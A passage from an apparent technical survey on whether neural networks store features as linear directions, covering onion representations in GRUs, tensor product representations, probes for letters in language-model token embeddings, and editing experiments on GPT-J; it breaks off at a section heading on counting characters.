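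The first letter is linearly separable, with a threshold at 0. So is "contains a", because "bbb", the only string without an "a", has the lowest value. But no threshold separates the strings whose second letter is "a", or those that contain "ab", from the rest. The value still carries some linear information about later letters, with an AUC of 0.75 for the second letter and 0.63 for the third.

Giving each letter its own axis doesn't make the second letter linearly separable. With a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1), the two-letter strings "aa", "ab", "ba" and "bb" become (1.4, 0), (1, 0.4), (0.4, 1) and (0, 1.4). These points lie on a line in that order, so strings with "a" in second place alternate with those with "b" there. This happens because "a" contributes in the same direction wherever it occurs.

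Editing with the difference of means still works exactly. Strings with "a" in second place average 0.4 and the others average −0.4. Subtracting the difference, 0.8, from the value for "aab" gives 0.44, the value for "abb". The magnitude edit on the GRUs likewise adds a fixed vector for each combination of old symbol, new symbol and position. In Park and colleagues' terms, the onion fits the intervention reading of "is a direction" but not the measurement reading, so an experimenter who tested only edits might conclude that an onion is linear.

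An onion representation can contain information that neither a linear probe nor an MLP probe recovers. At width 64, the linear probe recovered 1% of strings and the MLP probe 4%, although the GRU itself repeated 97% from the same memory. A probe designed for onions, which reads the dominant symbol, subtracts its scaled vector and repeats these steps, also recovered 97%.

The one-axis example suggests why the MLP failed. As the value rises from lowest to highest, the correct answer changes once for the first letter, three times for the second, seven times for the third and 511 times for the ninth. A single layer of ReLU units reading this one number would need at least 510 bends to follow all the changes for the ninth letter, while a decoder that removes one letter at a time needs only nine steps. A GRU has many coordinates with different rates of decay, so its letters may be easier to decode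 than in this example, though evidently still hard for the MLP.

Numerical precision limits how many layers an onion can have. In the 16-bit format that Csordás and colleagues used, numbers between 1 and 2 are about 0.008 apart. With a factor of 0.4, changing the seventh letter moves the value by 0.0082, but changing the eighth moves it by only 0.0033, so one number could hold about seven letters. The GRUs handled nine, probably by combining many coordinates.

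### Whether narrow networks need onions

A shortage of dimensions seems an obvious explanation for the onions. Nine positions and 30 symbols make 270 combinations, which can't all have independent directions in 64 dimensions. An onion needs only 30 directions and a set of scales.

A GRU of width 64 can also solve the task with a mostly linear memory. Csordás and colleagues trained a second set of GRUs that received blanks during output instead of the symbols they had just produced. At width 64, these repeated all the test strings, and a linear probe recovered 89% of strings from their memory, compared with 1% in the ordinary GRUs. Pair-subspace edits worked 95% of the time, so the edits probably didn't fail on the ordinary narrow GRUs because of a fault in the method.

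The difference seems to depend on the feedback. To peel an onion, a decoder has to subtract the right symbol, which an ordinary GRU receives as its next input. A new GRU decoder trained on the onions without this feedback recovered only 25% of strings. An onion is therefore useful to a narrow network, but the network needs the feedback to decode it reliably. A small network trained to answer "yes" or "no" to whether a string contains "ab" has no such feedback, so it may be less likely to learn an onion.

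Csordás and colleagues thought that onions could also emerge in transformers and state-space models, but they tested neither, so it is unclear how far the result extends to other architectures. A transformer can use attention to copy a symbol from its original position, so it doesn't have to compress the whole string into one vector to repeat it. State-space models, a newer family, do have to compress the string because, like GRUs, they carry a fixed-size memory from symbol to symbol. Csordás and colleagues' broader reason for concern about large language models is that these models have to represent an enormous number of features in a comparatively small residual stream.

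Onion representations are also poorly suited to many tasks. They work well for reading symbols in order or in reverse, but getting the fifth letter requires removing the first four. A network that must find a letter at an arbitrary position would probably do better with a different arrangement.

### States as sums of symbol and position

*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, from August 2026, proposes such an arrangement. Each symbol has a vector f, called a filler, and each position has a vector r, called a role, so "b in third place" is the product of two vectors rather than one indivisible concept. The network stores a string as the sum of these products. This scheme, the tensor product representation, goes back to Paul Smolensky's work in the 1980s. For 20 symbols and six positions, it needs only 26 learned vectors, compared with 120 if every combination had its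 own.

The product of two vectors here is a table that contains every number in f multiplied by every number in r. Suppose "a" is (1, 0), "b" is (0, 1), first place is (1, 0) and second place is (1, 1). The string "ab" is then the sum of two tables, written row by row:

[1 0; 0 0] + [0 0; 1 1] = [1 0; 1 1].

The string "ba" gives [1 1; 1 0], so the order of the letters affects the result.

To read the symbol in a given position, one multiplies the table by that position's unbinding vector, which has a dot product of 1 with that position's vector and 0 with all the others. The unbinding vector for the first position is (1, −1). Multiplying the table for "ab" by it gives (1 − 0, 1 − 1) = (1, 0), which is "a". The unbinding vector for the second position is (0, 1), and multiplying by it gives (0, 1), which is "b".

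Each step is linear, so together they form a linear probe. The score for "the symbol at position i is a" is the dot product of the vector for "a" with the unbound result. In the example, the score for "a" in the first position is the top-left number in the table minus the top-right number. This score is 1 for "ab" and 0 for "ba".

A real network doesn't hold this table directly. The account assumes that its state is h = W·(the table as one long vector) + b, so the probe must first undo W and b. The full probe has three steps:

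1. Subtract b from h and multiply by an approximate inverse of W to recover the table.
2. Multiply the table by the unbinding vector for position i.
3. Take the dot product with each symbol's vector and choose the symbol with the highest score.

The approximate inverse is the weakest part of the method. The networks had 256 coordinates, while the tables had 64 × 64 = 4,096, so a full table can't generally be recovered. The inverse worked in practice with a suitable ridge term. The paper gives no principled explanation for this, but suggests that the tables may occupy only a small part of the 4,096-dimensional space.

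The experiments used simple recurrent networks (RNNs), GRUs and LSTMs. Each network read six symbols from a set of 20 and learned to either copy or reverse them perfectly. A separate model then learned symbol vectors, position vectors, W and b that reproduced each network's state from the list of symbols and positions. When these reconstructions replaced the real states, the networks still produced the entire correct sequence 99.97% of the time on average, so the reconstructions preserved nearly everything that affected the output.

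The next table compares the probes built from these vectors with ordinary trained linear probes. The first two score columns are averages of the accuracies the paper gives for the six positions. Random guessing would be right 5% of the time.

| Network and task | Trained probe | Constructed probe | Trained probe at its worst position |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNN, copy | 99.9% | 97.1% | 99.8% |
| RNN, reverse | 100% | 98.5% | 100% |
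| GRU, copy | 98.1% | 96.0% | 94.3% |
| GRU, reverse | 89.1% | 86.0% | 58.7% |
| LSTM, copy | 92.8% | 90.1% | 85.1% |
| LSTM, reverse | 83.0% | 81.5% | 65.9% |

The constructed probes did nearly as well as the trained ones, and their errors tended to fall at the same positions. But the scores don't show that every symbol has a separating direction. In the GRU that reversed strings, the trained probe identified the last symbol perfectly but the first only 58.7% of the time, even though the network always output both correctly.

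This pattern would be expected if the networks used a partly onion-like representation. When reversing, a network outputs the last symbol first, so that symbol would have the largest scale and be the easiest to read. In copying, where the first symbol comes out first, the probes for the first position were perfect and those for later positions were somewhat less accurate. The paper didn't test for onions, and all its networks had width 256, so it doesn't show how well the account describes the narrowest GRUs.

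The two accounts are compatible as descriptions of how a network builds its state. An onion on one axis is also a sum of symbols multiplied by positions, with the position vectors reduced to the single numbers 1, 0.4 and 0.16. However, it has no unbinding vector, because no number u satisfies both u·1 = 1 and u·0.4 = 0. In general, unbinding vectors are guaranteed only if the position vectors are linearly independent, which requires at least as many dimensions as positions. A state can therefore be a sum of simple terms even if a linear readout can't recover each one.

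Even perfect unbinding wouldn't make every letter pattern linearly separable. It gives the letter at each position, and a linear classifier on those letters can't separate all strings that contain "ab" from those that don't.

Similar probes also work on language models, at least for words in sentences that all have the same form. The roles here were subject, verb and object instead of positions. For sentences such as "the carpenter will see the magician", a trained linear probe on Qwen3-8B, an open language model, identified the subject 99.9% of the time, and a constructed probe did so 99.7% of the time.

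### A feature stored as distance from zero

A network can also use one axis for two unrelated yes-or-no features. An example comes from *Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1* (2026), a contest by BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses. BlueDot trained a classifier to detect eight features of short texts, such as whether a text mentions a food, names a person or is phrased as a question. It told entrants that one layer represented seven of the features linearly and asked them to find the eighth. These are surface features of texts, not of characters, and the classifier's input came from a sentence encoder that reads words and pieces of words.

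The layer had 64 dimensions, and the eighth feature was whether the text mentions a country. In one entrant's analysis, a linear probe for "country" had an AUC of 0.487, about chance, while an MLP probe had an AUC of 0.987. For each of the other features, both kinds of probe scored at least 0.994.

Most of the information about countries was on the axis that the network used for food. The sign of an activation's projection on this axis showed whether the text mentioned a food, and its distance from zero showed whether the text mentioned a country. With made-up values, the four kinds of text could look like this:

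| Text mentions | Projection on the food axis | Squared projection |
|---|---|---|
| food, no country | 2 | 4 |
| food and a country | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| a country, no food | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| neither | −2 | 4 |

A threshold at 0 separates the texts about food from the rest. The texts about countries lie in the middle of the projection, as strings with exactly one "a" do on a count direction, so no threshold on the projection separates them, but a threshold on its square does. In the actual network, the squared projection had an AUC of 0.976 for "country", nearly as high as the MLP probe. The two features were statistically independent in the data, so the network hadn't simply learned that foods and countries tend to occur together.

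The difference of means fails here because both classes in the made-up table have a mean of 0. The real classes were similar in this respect, as assigning each text to the class with the nearer mean was right 49.5% of the time. The difference of means fails for a different reason in the onion, where the class means differ and their difference is useful for editing.

Another entrant described the pattern more fully, using a plane. Texts that mention a country lay near its centre and other texts lay farther out, while the direction from the centre depended on food and sentiment. The food axis is one direction in this plane. Edits confirmed that the network used the distance from the centre. Moving texts without a country towards the centre changed the network's answer about countries in 82% of cases, and moving texts with a country outwards changed it in 99%. These edits changed the answers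 about the other seven features in about 1% of cases.

Just before the layer's ReLU, a linear probe could read "country" almost entirely from 53 coordinates that were negative for nearly every text. The ReLU set these to zero, which removed the linear signal and left only the version based on distance. The next layer turned distance back into a linear signal, using units that each respond on one side of a line in the plane. A researcher who probed only between these steps would have missed the feature, even though it was linearly readable just before and just after. The same could happen with a letter pattern, which is a good reason to probe both before and after each ReLU.

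On the puzzle's page, BlueDot contrasts its network with most others and asks entrants to train one with an even stranger encoding, but doesn't say whether it built its own encoding in deliberately. The entrant who studied the plane suspected that BlueDot had trained the network specifically to defeat linear probes at that layer. If so, the puzzle shows that a network can compute with such an encoding, but gives little indication of how often ordinary training produces one.

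### When the label is wrong

A linear probe can also fail because the researcher chose the wrong label. The best-known case is the Othello experiment cited by Lee and colleagues, which Neel Nanda and colleagues ran in 2023 on a transformer trained on game records. Linear probes classified stones poorly as "black" or "white", but almost perfectly as "mine" (belonging to the player about to move) or "yours" (belonging to the opponent). Without the second result, the first could have been mistaken for evidence of a nonlinear representation.

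Both results can be true of the same activations. Suppose the network stores m, which is 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and t, which is 1 if Black moves next and −1 if White does. A stone is black if m and t have the same sign.

| Next to move | Stone is | (m, t) | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | mine | (1, 1) | black |
| Black | yours | (−1, 1) | white |
| White | mine | (1, −1) | white |
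| White | yours | (−1, −1) | black |

"Mine or yours" depends only on the first coordinate. "Black or white" is the exclusive or of the two coordinates, so no line can separate black from white, and if the four cases are equally common, the points for each colour have a mean of (0, 0). The network is more accurately described as storing something else, from which colour can be calculated. But the usual comparison of linear and MLP probes would suggest that it stores colour nonlinearly, because an MLP probe would succeed where a linear probe fails.

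If a linear probe fails on the full data but succeeds within each group defined by some variable, that variable is probably part of the label the network uses. For example, a probe for colour would succeed on positions where Black moves next, because "black" and "mine" are the same label there. It would also succeed on positions where White moves next, but with its direction reversed.

Letter positions can cause the same confusion. A network might store "the letter two places before the end is b", while the researcher probes for "the third letter is b". In five-letter strings, these are the same pattern. In a dataset of mixed lengths, the two patterns differ, and a probe for the third letter could fail even though the network has a direction for the pattern it stores. Fitting the probe separately for each length would reveal the problem.

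Relabelling can partly explain the puzzle network too. In the made-up table above, "food but no country" lies at one end of the axis and "neither" at the other, so a threshold can separate each from the rest. One could describe the axis using these two features without mentioning "country". But BlueDot trained the network to output "country", and the edits changed almost nothing except that answer, so it is hard to argue that the network doesn't use "country" as a feature.

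The onion is harder to explain in this way. In the three-letter example, "begins with aa" has a threshold, but "begins with ab" lies in the middle, and the network must output the second letter whatever the first one is. Lee and colleagues therefore count the GRUs as a counterexample to the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, which claims that networks store every feature they use as a direction. A more cautious version, that networks store the vast majority of features this way, could still be true, since the counterexamples are a few small networks trained on one task.

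These networks give little reason to doubt that directions are common when a network is wide enough for them. Narrow GRUs used onion representations and wider ones used separate subspaces, even though their training did not reward linearity. The risk of an onion representation in a character-level transformer is probably greatest when the network is narrow, has a large alphabet and must reproduce its input from a single vector. A network of width 64 that reads three letters and answers one question about them meets only the first condition.

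## Probing and editing the letters inside pretrained models' tokens

A large language model that reads "cat" as one token never receives the letters "c", "a" and "t", so any directions in its activations that represent letters can only come from training. In a character-level network, each letter has its own embedding, which makes some letter patterns easy to separate from the start.

A language model receives its training text as token IDs, so it can only learn about spelling from which tokens occur near which others. If an engineer swapped the spellings of "cat" and "the" in the tokenizer's list after converting the text to IDs, the model would receive the same IDs and learn the same embeddings. Nearby tokens can carry information about spelling in several ways. For example, some texts spell a word out as "c a t", and adverbs, many of which end in "ly", occur in similar places in sentences.

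### Spelling in token embeddings

The spelling of a token doesn't depend on its context, so researchers first looked for it in the token embeddings. Itzhak and Levy (2021), in *Models In a Spelling Bee*, trained a small transformer to spell a token letter by letter from its embedding alone. For each model, they trained this probe on 32,000 tokens and tested it on 1,000 others. It spelled 32.9% of the test tokens correctly for GPT-2 Medium and 31.8% for RoBERTa-Large, a model trained to fill in missing words. With random vectors in place of the embeddings, it spelled none correctly.

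Some of this success came from related tokens, since a probe that has learned to spell "dog" can more easily spell "dogs". When Itzhak and Levy removed the 20 tokens most similar to each test token from the training set, along with any that shared its dictionary form, the scores fell to 16.5% and 17.7%.

The embeddings could hold much more information about spelling. When Itzhak and Levy trained RoBERTa-Large's 1,024-dimensional embeddings specifically to encode spelling, a new probe spelled 93.5% of held-out tokens correctly. Yet a language model that started from these embeddings had almost the same loss after 1,000 training steps as one that started from random embeddings. Predicting text seems to require either only limited information about spelling or information that a model learns quickly.

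Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters*, used a simpler task. For each model, they trained 26 MLP probes, one per letter, to detect whether a token contains that letter. Half of the tokens in each dataset had the letter, and they kept tokens with the same dictionary form together in either the training set or the test set. The average F1 was 93.7 out of 100 for GPT-J, an open 6-billion-parameter model. It was 84.3 for GPT-2, 67.6 for the older GloVe word vectors, and about 50 for random vectors.

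The scores for individual letters in GPT-J ranged from about 0.83 to 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1. Rare letters such as "j", "q" and "x" scored highest and vowels lowest. These scores can't average 0.937 when several vowels are below 0.86, so the average and the letter scores probably come from different settings.

Both studies used nonlinear probes, so neither tested whether the letters have directions.

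### How letters get into the embeddings

Alphabetical lists probably play only a small part in how models learn the letters in their tokens. Kaushal and Mahowald tested this explanation along with several others. Such lists place words with the same first letter together, so if models learned from them, the first letter should be much easier to detect than the others. But the probes detected 95.2% of first letters and 94.5% of second letters.

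Grammar is another possible source. About 12% of English words contain a "y", but 85% of adverbs do, so a probe can identify many words containing "y" by recognising adverbs. The "y" probe was most confident about the tokens "lly", "selectively", "subtly" and "mechanically". To measure this effect, Kaushal and Mahowald trained probes that received only a token's likely part of speech and whether it was likely to be a name. These probes had an average F1 of 61.2, compared with 49.7 for random vectors. Grammar therefore helps, especially with "s" and "y", but doesn't explain most of GPT-J's score.

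The third explanation is that information about letters is an efficient way for a model to connect different tokenizations of the same word, which can help it predict text. GPT-J's tokenizer has a single token for "dictionary" after a space, but splits the word into "d" and "ictionary" when there is no space before it. It splits the misspelling "dicionary" into "d", "icion" and "ary". Kaushal and Mahowald estimated that a long word like "dictionary", with its variants and misspellings, would have over 200 different tokenizations in their sample of text.

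They tested this idea by training simple word vectors on text in which they split some words at random. Splitting 5% of words raised the average F1 from 63.2 to 66.0, but splitting 50% lowered it to 62.3, probably because each token then occurred less often in the limited text. The effect is small and was measured in word vectors, so it shows that varied tokenization can help a model learn spelling, but not how much it helped GPT-J.

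### Linear probes on GPT-J

In a post on the forum LessWrong, Watkins and Bloom used linear probes to repeat the search for letters in GPT-J's embeddings. Each probe had a weight for each of the 4,096 dimensions, plus a constant. With little tuning, the probes predicted whether a token contains a given letter with F1 scores close to those of Kaushal and Mahowald's MLP probes.

For "j", "q", "x" and "z", the linear probes scored higher than the MLP probes. Since an MLP can do anything a linear probe can, Watkins and Bloom suggested that this might be due to overfitting. They had scored their probes on all 46,893 tokens made up of English letters, including those used for training.

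When Watkins and Bloom asked GPT-J whether a word contained a certain letter and allowed only a one-token answer, it answered "yes" to nearly everything. A linear probe can therefore detect a letter in an embedding even when the model can't correctly answer a direct question about it.

Watkins and Bloom turned to first letters because GPT-J could give these in a single token. After two examples, GPT-J correctly completed sentences like 'The string "peace" begins with the letter' for 96.7% of tokens. They then trained 26 linear probes, one for each first letter, and chose the letter whose probe vector had the highest cosine similarity to the token's embedding. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. This method was correct for 98.7% of tokens.

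Identifying a token's first letter by the highest of 26 scores is easier than perfectly separating the tokens that begin with each letter from the rest. For example, when Watkins and Bloom ranked all the tokens by their similarity to the "s" vector, the first 2,132 began with "s". The next token began with a different letter, so it ranked above about half of the 4,266 tokens that begin with "s".

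The probes and GPT-J mostly failed on different tokens, which is evidence against GPT-J using exactly the same rule as the probes. Their similar accuracies could still suggest that GPT-J also compares these 26 scores.

### Removing the first letter

To test whether GPT-J used the directions, Watkins and Bloom changed a token's embedding x before the model processed it. With ŵ for the probe vector of the token's first letter, scaled to length 1, the edit was

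x′ = x − k(x·ŵ)ŵ.

Setting k = 1 projects the embedding onto the hyperplane perpendicular to ŵ, so their dot product is 0. Setting k = 2 reflects the embedding across this hyperplane, which reverses the sign of the dot product. Larger values of k move it further in the same direction.

| Edit | Nearest-probe rule wrong | GPT-J wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3% | 3.3% |
| Projection (k = 1) | 25.6% | 5.5% |
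| Reflection (k = 2) | 97.5% | 25.2% |

GPT-J still answered correctly for 94.5% of tokens after the projection, so it does not rely on the same threshold as the probes. All 26 probes had a negative constant b, so w·x′ + b is negative after the projection and the probe for the right letter outputs "no". If GPT-J used that threshold, almost all its answers would have been wrong.

But a comparison between letters could produce this result. The next table shows made-up scores for "peace", assuming that the edit changes only the score for "p".

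| Edit | "p" score | "e" score | "a" score | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | −0.01 | −0.03 | p |
| Projection | 0 | −0.01 | −0.03 | p |
| Reflection | −0.10 | −0.01 | −0.03 | e |

For most tokens, the correct letter was the only one of the 26 with a positive score, so its score was still the highest after the projection set it to 0. The nearest-probe rule therefore usually still picked the correct letter.

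The reflection made GPT-J wrong for 25.2% of tokens, so its answers depended partly on the probe directions. The nearest-probe rule was wrong for 97.5%, and GPT-J should have failed about as often if it had used only those directions, so it must have had other information about the first letter.

That other information could also be linear. In the four-point example, the direction (1, 0) separates the classes perfectly. Projecting it out leaves class means of (0, 3) and (0, −3), so another linear probe can still do better than guessing. To remove all the linear information, the experimenters would have needed an edit that makes the class means equal, such as the one by Belrose and colleagues. If GPT-J could still name the first letter after such an edit, it would have to be using nonlinear information.

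After the reflection, 91% of GPT-J's wrong answers were another letter from the same token, most often the second. Random damage to the embedding would be unlikely to produce this pattern, so the kind of error is stronger evidence than the number of errors. Watkins and Bloom don't report how often a random push of the same length changed the first-letter answer, which would have been a useful control.

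They also checked whether the edits destroyed a word's meaning. For "hatred", GPT-J changed its answer from "h" to "a" at k = 2 but still defined the word as a strong feeling of dislike at k = 10. For "contact", it kept answering "c" even at k = 29, the largest value tested. By k = 100, the definitions had usually become unrelated phrases about small round objects or members of a group. Pushing an embedding far enough in a random direction had the same effect, so very large edits aren't informative about letters.

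### Adding a different first letter

Watkins and Bloom also added another letter's probe vector to the embedding. In 300 trials, GPT-J gave the new letter 94% of the time. Most of the failures involved "q", "x", "y" or "z", whose probe vectors were the shortest. Scaling all the vectors to the same length raised the success rate to 98%.

The results depended on the size of the edit. Token embeddings lie about 1.0 from their average, and the successful edits had a length of about 0.61. Edits half that long almost never changed the letter, while edits twice that long nearly always did but badly distorted the definitions. The directions can therefore control GPT-J's answer, but only with edits that push embeddings to the edge of the region where real tokens lie.

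A probe vector may not be the best choice for such an edit. In AxBench, the difference of means steered models more than twice as well as a probe with similar detection accuracy. The difference of means between tokens that begin with "m" and those that begin with "p" might change the letter with a smaller edit, but Watkins and Bloom used only probe vectors.

### A linear classifier that failed

Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, report the opposite result in a footnote. They write that a linear classifier was "incapable of extracting character-level information from embeddings", but give no scores for it. They used MLP probes instead, one for each of the first five letter positions, and each probe chose among 26 letters.

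The experiment covered four models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters and used only lowercase tokens that begin a word and have at least five letters. The probes were trained on 90% of these tokens and tested on the rest, and this was repeated ten times. Accuracy for the first letter was above 80% in LLaMA3-8B, Gemma-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, but much lower in Amber-6.7B, which has the smallest vocabulary. Accuracy fell with each later letter.

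The models could spell better than these probes suggest. Given three examples, every model gave the first letter correctly for over 94% of tokens and the fifth for over 70%. LLaMA3-8B spelled 94.4% of tokens without a mistake, and Amber spelled 58.9%.

Hiraoka and Inui therefore probed later layers while the models were spelling. To predict the "k" in "token", for example, the probe used the activation at the position where the model had just produced "t" and "o". Accuracy was moderate in the early layers, usually fell in the middle, and then rose sharply at what they call the breakthrough layer. In LLaMA3-8B, this layer was a little under halfway through the network. In three of the four models, it was also the layer with the most attention to the token being spelled, so the models may collect much of the spelling information from that token there.

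In the last layers, the probes predicted all five letters almost perfectly. This is expected because the letter a model is about to output is linearly readable from its last activation. The later probes also had access to the letters already produced. After "t", "o", "k" and "e", the letter "n" is a good guess even without the original token. The embedding probes had neither advantage, so comparing them with the later ones overstates how much spelling information the layers add.

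### Why the results differ

It would be surprising if a linear classifier could extract no information about a letter, because by the theorem of Belrose and colleagues, tokens with and without the letter would then have the same mean embedding. That is unlikely for "y", if only because many adverbs end in it. Hiraoka and Inui probably mean that the accuracy was too low to be useful.

Watkins and Bloom's linear rule was 98.7% accurate on first letters, while Hiraoka and Inui's MLP probes had accuracies starting from just over 80% in the better models. An MLP can represent any linear rule, so linearity can't fully explain the gap. Something else must have made the second task harder or the first one look easier. The number of possible answers isn't the reason, since both methods had to choose among 26 letters.

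One possible reason is that the probe was scored on its training tokens. It had 46,893 tokens and 4,096 dimensions, or only about 11 tokens per dimension. By a rough calculation, if the 26 letters were equally common and assigned to tokens at random, a least-squares probe would still get about 37% of its training tokens right, compared with 4% of new ones. Memorising alone can't explain 98.7% accuracy, but accuracy on new tokens could be much lower.

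Related tokens would also help. GPT-J's vocabulary has many near-duplicates that differ only in a capital letter or a leading space. Itzhak and Levy's scores for GPT-2, which has the same vocabulary, fell by half when they removed related tokens. Hiraoka and Inui's selection excludes variants with capitals or without a space, but not pairs like "walked" and "walking".

Hiraoka and Inui's linear classifier may also have had too little data. For LLaMA3-8B, it had about 17,750 training tokens for 4,096-dimensional embeddings, or roughly four per dimension. For Amber, it had about 5,500 tokens for the same number of dimensions, few enough that, by Cover's theorem, a hyperplane could almost certainly separate them even with random labels. They stopped training when the training loss stopped improving and mention no penalty on the weights, so the classifier could have memorised its training tokens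 and failed on others.

Hiraoka and Inui argue that the small dataset doesn't explain Amber's low scores, because the same probes worked reasonably well on its intermediate layers. But a probe needs fewer examples when the signal is clearer, so the small dataset could still have contributed to the low scores.

Token length may also matter. Kaushal and Mahowald found that letters were easier to detect in short tokens, and Hiraoka and Inui excluded all tokens with fewer than five letters. The choice of model matters as well. Using the same method, Kaushal and Mahowald got an average F1 of 78.5 for one version of BERT, an older model, and 93.7 for GPT-J. Watkins and Bloom tested only GPT-J, and Hiraoka and Inui didn't test it.

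A direct comparison would require training linear and MLP probes on the same tokens from both GPT-J and LLaMA3-8B, keeping related words on the same side of the train-test split and tuning the weight penalty. If the linear probe did nearly as well as the MLP on new tokens, the letters would have directions, even if both probes scored well below 98.7%. GPT-J's embeddings very likely have a strong linear signal for the first letter, since the edits changed the model's answers as expected. The evidence for later letters is much weaker.

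### First letters and sparse autoencoders

Research on sparse autoencoders offers more evidence that first letters correspond to directions in activation space. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes for first letters on the activations of Google's Gemma models. For each letter, they then searched Gemma Scope, a published collection of sparse autoencoders trained on these models, for the feature whose direction was most similar to the probe's.

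Many of these features seemed to track a first letter, but none of the autoencoders matched the linear probes. One cause was what Chanin and colleagues call feature absorption. A feature for "begins with s" might be active for most words that start with s but not for "short", because a more specific feature for "short" also carries the information about the "s". Sparse autoencoders are trained to use few features at a time, so using one feature instead of two is an advantage.

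Because of absorption, an autoencoder can fail to find a clean feature for a letter even when the model has a direction for that letter. Conversely, the direction mentioned earlier for words that begin with "w" in Pythia-70M may miss some of those words, and only a comparison with labelled words would reveal this.

Researchers have since turned this experiment into a standard test for new autoencoders. *Tree SAE* (2026) uses it, and *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies it to GPT-2. The second paper gives GPT-2 up to ten examples of words with their first letters and treats the linear probe's direction as the reference. It averages its results only over letters for which the probe's F1 is above 0.6, so the test doesn't require every letter to have a good direction. These studies also probe activations inside the network, where the model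 may already have computed its answer, so they don't settle the dispute about embeddings.

### Substrings

Substrings of several letters are harder to study, because there are so many of them. Kaushal and Mahowald gave an MLP probe the embeddings of two tokens, such as "ome" and "some", and trained it to detect whether the first was a substring of the second. Its F1 was 86.6 for GPT-J. A probe given random vectors instead scored 70.0, because it can learn that a common string like "en" is more likely to be a substring than a rare one like "emies". The probe used both tokens' embeddings, so the result doesn't show that "contains ome" has its own direction.

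In *Beyond the Spelling Miracle*, Ciaccio, Sartor and colleagues (2025) studied substrings in four Pythia models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models, rather than probing them, to answer "yes" or "no" to questions like "Is _dis in dislike?", where the underscore marks the start of the word. The training set had about 5,300 questions based on 200 words, and the test set had over 1.2 million questions, almost all about other words.

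Fine-tuning changes the network, so good answers could reflect what it learned from the training questions. To check this, Ciaccio and colleagues fine-tuned randomly initialised models in the same way. These models did no better than always giving the same answer, so the information must have come from pretraining.

With substrings of all lengths combined, the largest model did best on those at the start of a word, where its F1 was at least 0.95, and generally did worst on those in the middle. For single letters in words without prefixes or suffixes, its F1 was 0.97 at the start, 0.77 in the middle and 0.79 at the end. This agrees with Hiraoka and Inui's finding that first letters are the easiest.

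Ciaccio and colleagues also compared meaningful parts of words (prefixes, roots and suffixes) with other substrings. Longer substrings were generally easier to recognise, so the fairest comparison is between substrings of the same length. The table gives F1 scores for the largest model on words built with a prefix or suffix.

| Substring | Meaningless | Meaningful |
|---|---|---|
| First two letters | 0.93 | 0.94 (prefix) |
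| Four letters in the middle | 0.78 | 0.91 (root) |
| Last two letters | 0.81 | 0.91 (suffix) |
| Last three letters | 0.86 | 0.89 (suffix) |

Meaning made the most difference for roots and two-letter suffixes and hardly any for prefixes. The model could be using meaning or grammar to answer some of the questions. For example, it might connect "like" with "unlikely" because their meanings are related, without detecting the letters they share.

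The models' scores may also partly reflect spelling that the tokenizer left visible. Ciaccio and colleagues' main results exclude questions that a model could answer by matching whole tokens. But if the tokenizer splits "consciously" into "consci", "ous" and "ly", a question about "ously" stays in the test, and a model could answer it by joining two tokens. Consistent with this, the models did best on words split into several tokens.

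These results also can't show whether a particular substring has its own direction. A model that answers accurately must separate "yes" from "no" in its last layer, but it can use the same direction for every question. Before fine-tuning, the activation for "drink" might not have had a direction for "contains dr".

### Spelling or grammar

Watkins and Bloom found that the tokens closest to some of their probe vectors had the expected endings, such as "ing". However, most words that end in "ing" are verb forms with a similar grammatical role, so a probe trained to detect the spelling could learn the grammar instead.

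The difference of means is especially vulnerable to this problem. Suppose 5% of words are adverbs. Given the shares above, adverbs would make up about 35% of the words with a "y" and under 1% of the words without one. The difference between the two groups' means would therefore contain about a third of the vector that distinguishes adverbs from other words, even if the network stored no information about the letter "y".

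In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2026) trained probes on 25 models and six languages to identify a word's grammatical inflection, such as plural or past tense, from its activation in a sentence. Linear probes were about 90–100% accurate in every layer for most languages, and MLP probes did no better. The linear probes were also much more accurate on inflections than on a control task with random labels. Inflections therefore seem to correspond to directions in activation space throughout these networks.

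It's less clear whether these directions encode grammar or spelling. Li and Subramani used the activation of a word's last token, so if a tokenizer splits "jumping" into "jump" and "ing", the probe can simply recognise "ing". They also didn't specifically examine words that have the same form but different grammatical roles.

The past tense provides a better test than "-ing", because English has words for all four combinations of spelling and grammar.

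| Word | Ends in "ed" | Past tense |
|---|---|---|
| walked | yes | yes |
| bed | yes | no |
| went | no | yes |
| walk | no | no |

Researchers could train a probe on regular verbs like "walk" and "walked" and then test it on "bed" and "went". A direction that encodes spelling would group "bed" with "walked", but one that encodes past tense would group "went" with it instead. The same test for "-ing" could use only words like "king", because every English present participle ends in "ing".

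Existing results partly support the grammatical explanation. Li and Subramani found that a word's identity became harder to extract linearly in later layers, while its inflection remained easy to extract. If the inflection probes depended only on recognising particular tokens, their accuracy would probably have fallen too. Grammar also remains useful for predicting the next word, whereas spelling usually doesn't.

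Ciaccio and colleagues found a related effect with "er" and "y". All four of their models recognised these endings better when they were suffixes, as in "faster", than when they were just part of a word, as in "corner". Accuracy on questions about suffixes also improved earlier in pretraining than accuracy on questions about most other substrings. But the largest model still did fairly well on meaningless endings, so grammar can't be its only source of information.

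Edits could test this more directly. Li and Subramani added vectors for different inflections to the activations and found that this usually changed a classifier's prediction, but they didn't measure the effect on the model's output. An experimenter could add an "-ing" direction to the activation for "walk" and then ask the model to spell the word. If it answered "walking", the direction would affect spelling, though possibly through grammar. Adding the same direction to a word with no "-ing" form, such as "table", would help distinguish an effect on spelling from one on grammar.

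First letters are less affected by this problem, because English grammar rarely depends on how a word begins. Prefixes are an exception, since many words that begin with "un" are negative. Watkins and Bloom's edits also changed the first letter GPT-J gave for "hatred" but not the definition it gave, which would be hard to explain if the direction encoded only meaning or grammar.

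## Probing pretrained models for counts of characters

Unlike a pattern such as "contains c", which divides strings into two groups, a count puts them in order. A network can place the activations for 0, 1, 2 and more "c"s along a straight line, along a curve, or in separate clusters. Linear probes can score well on all three arrangements, so a high score is evidence that the activations contain the count but little evidence of which arrangement the network uses.

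### Lines, arcs and clusters

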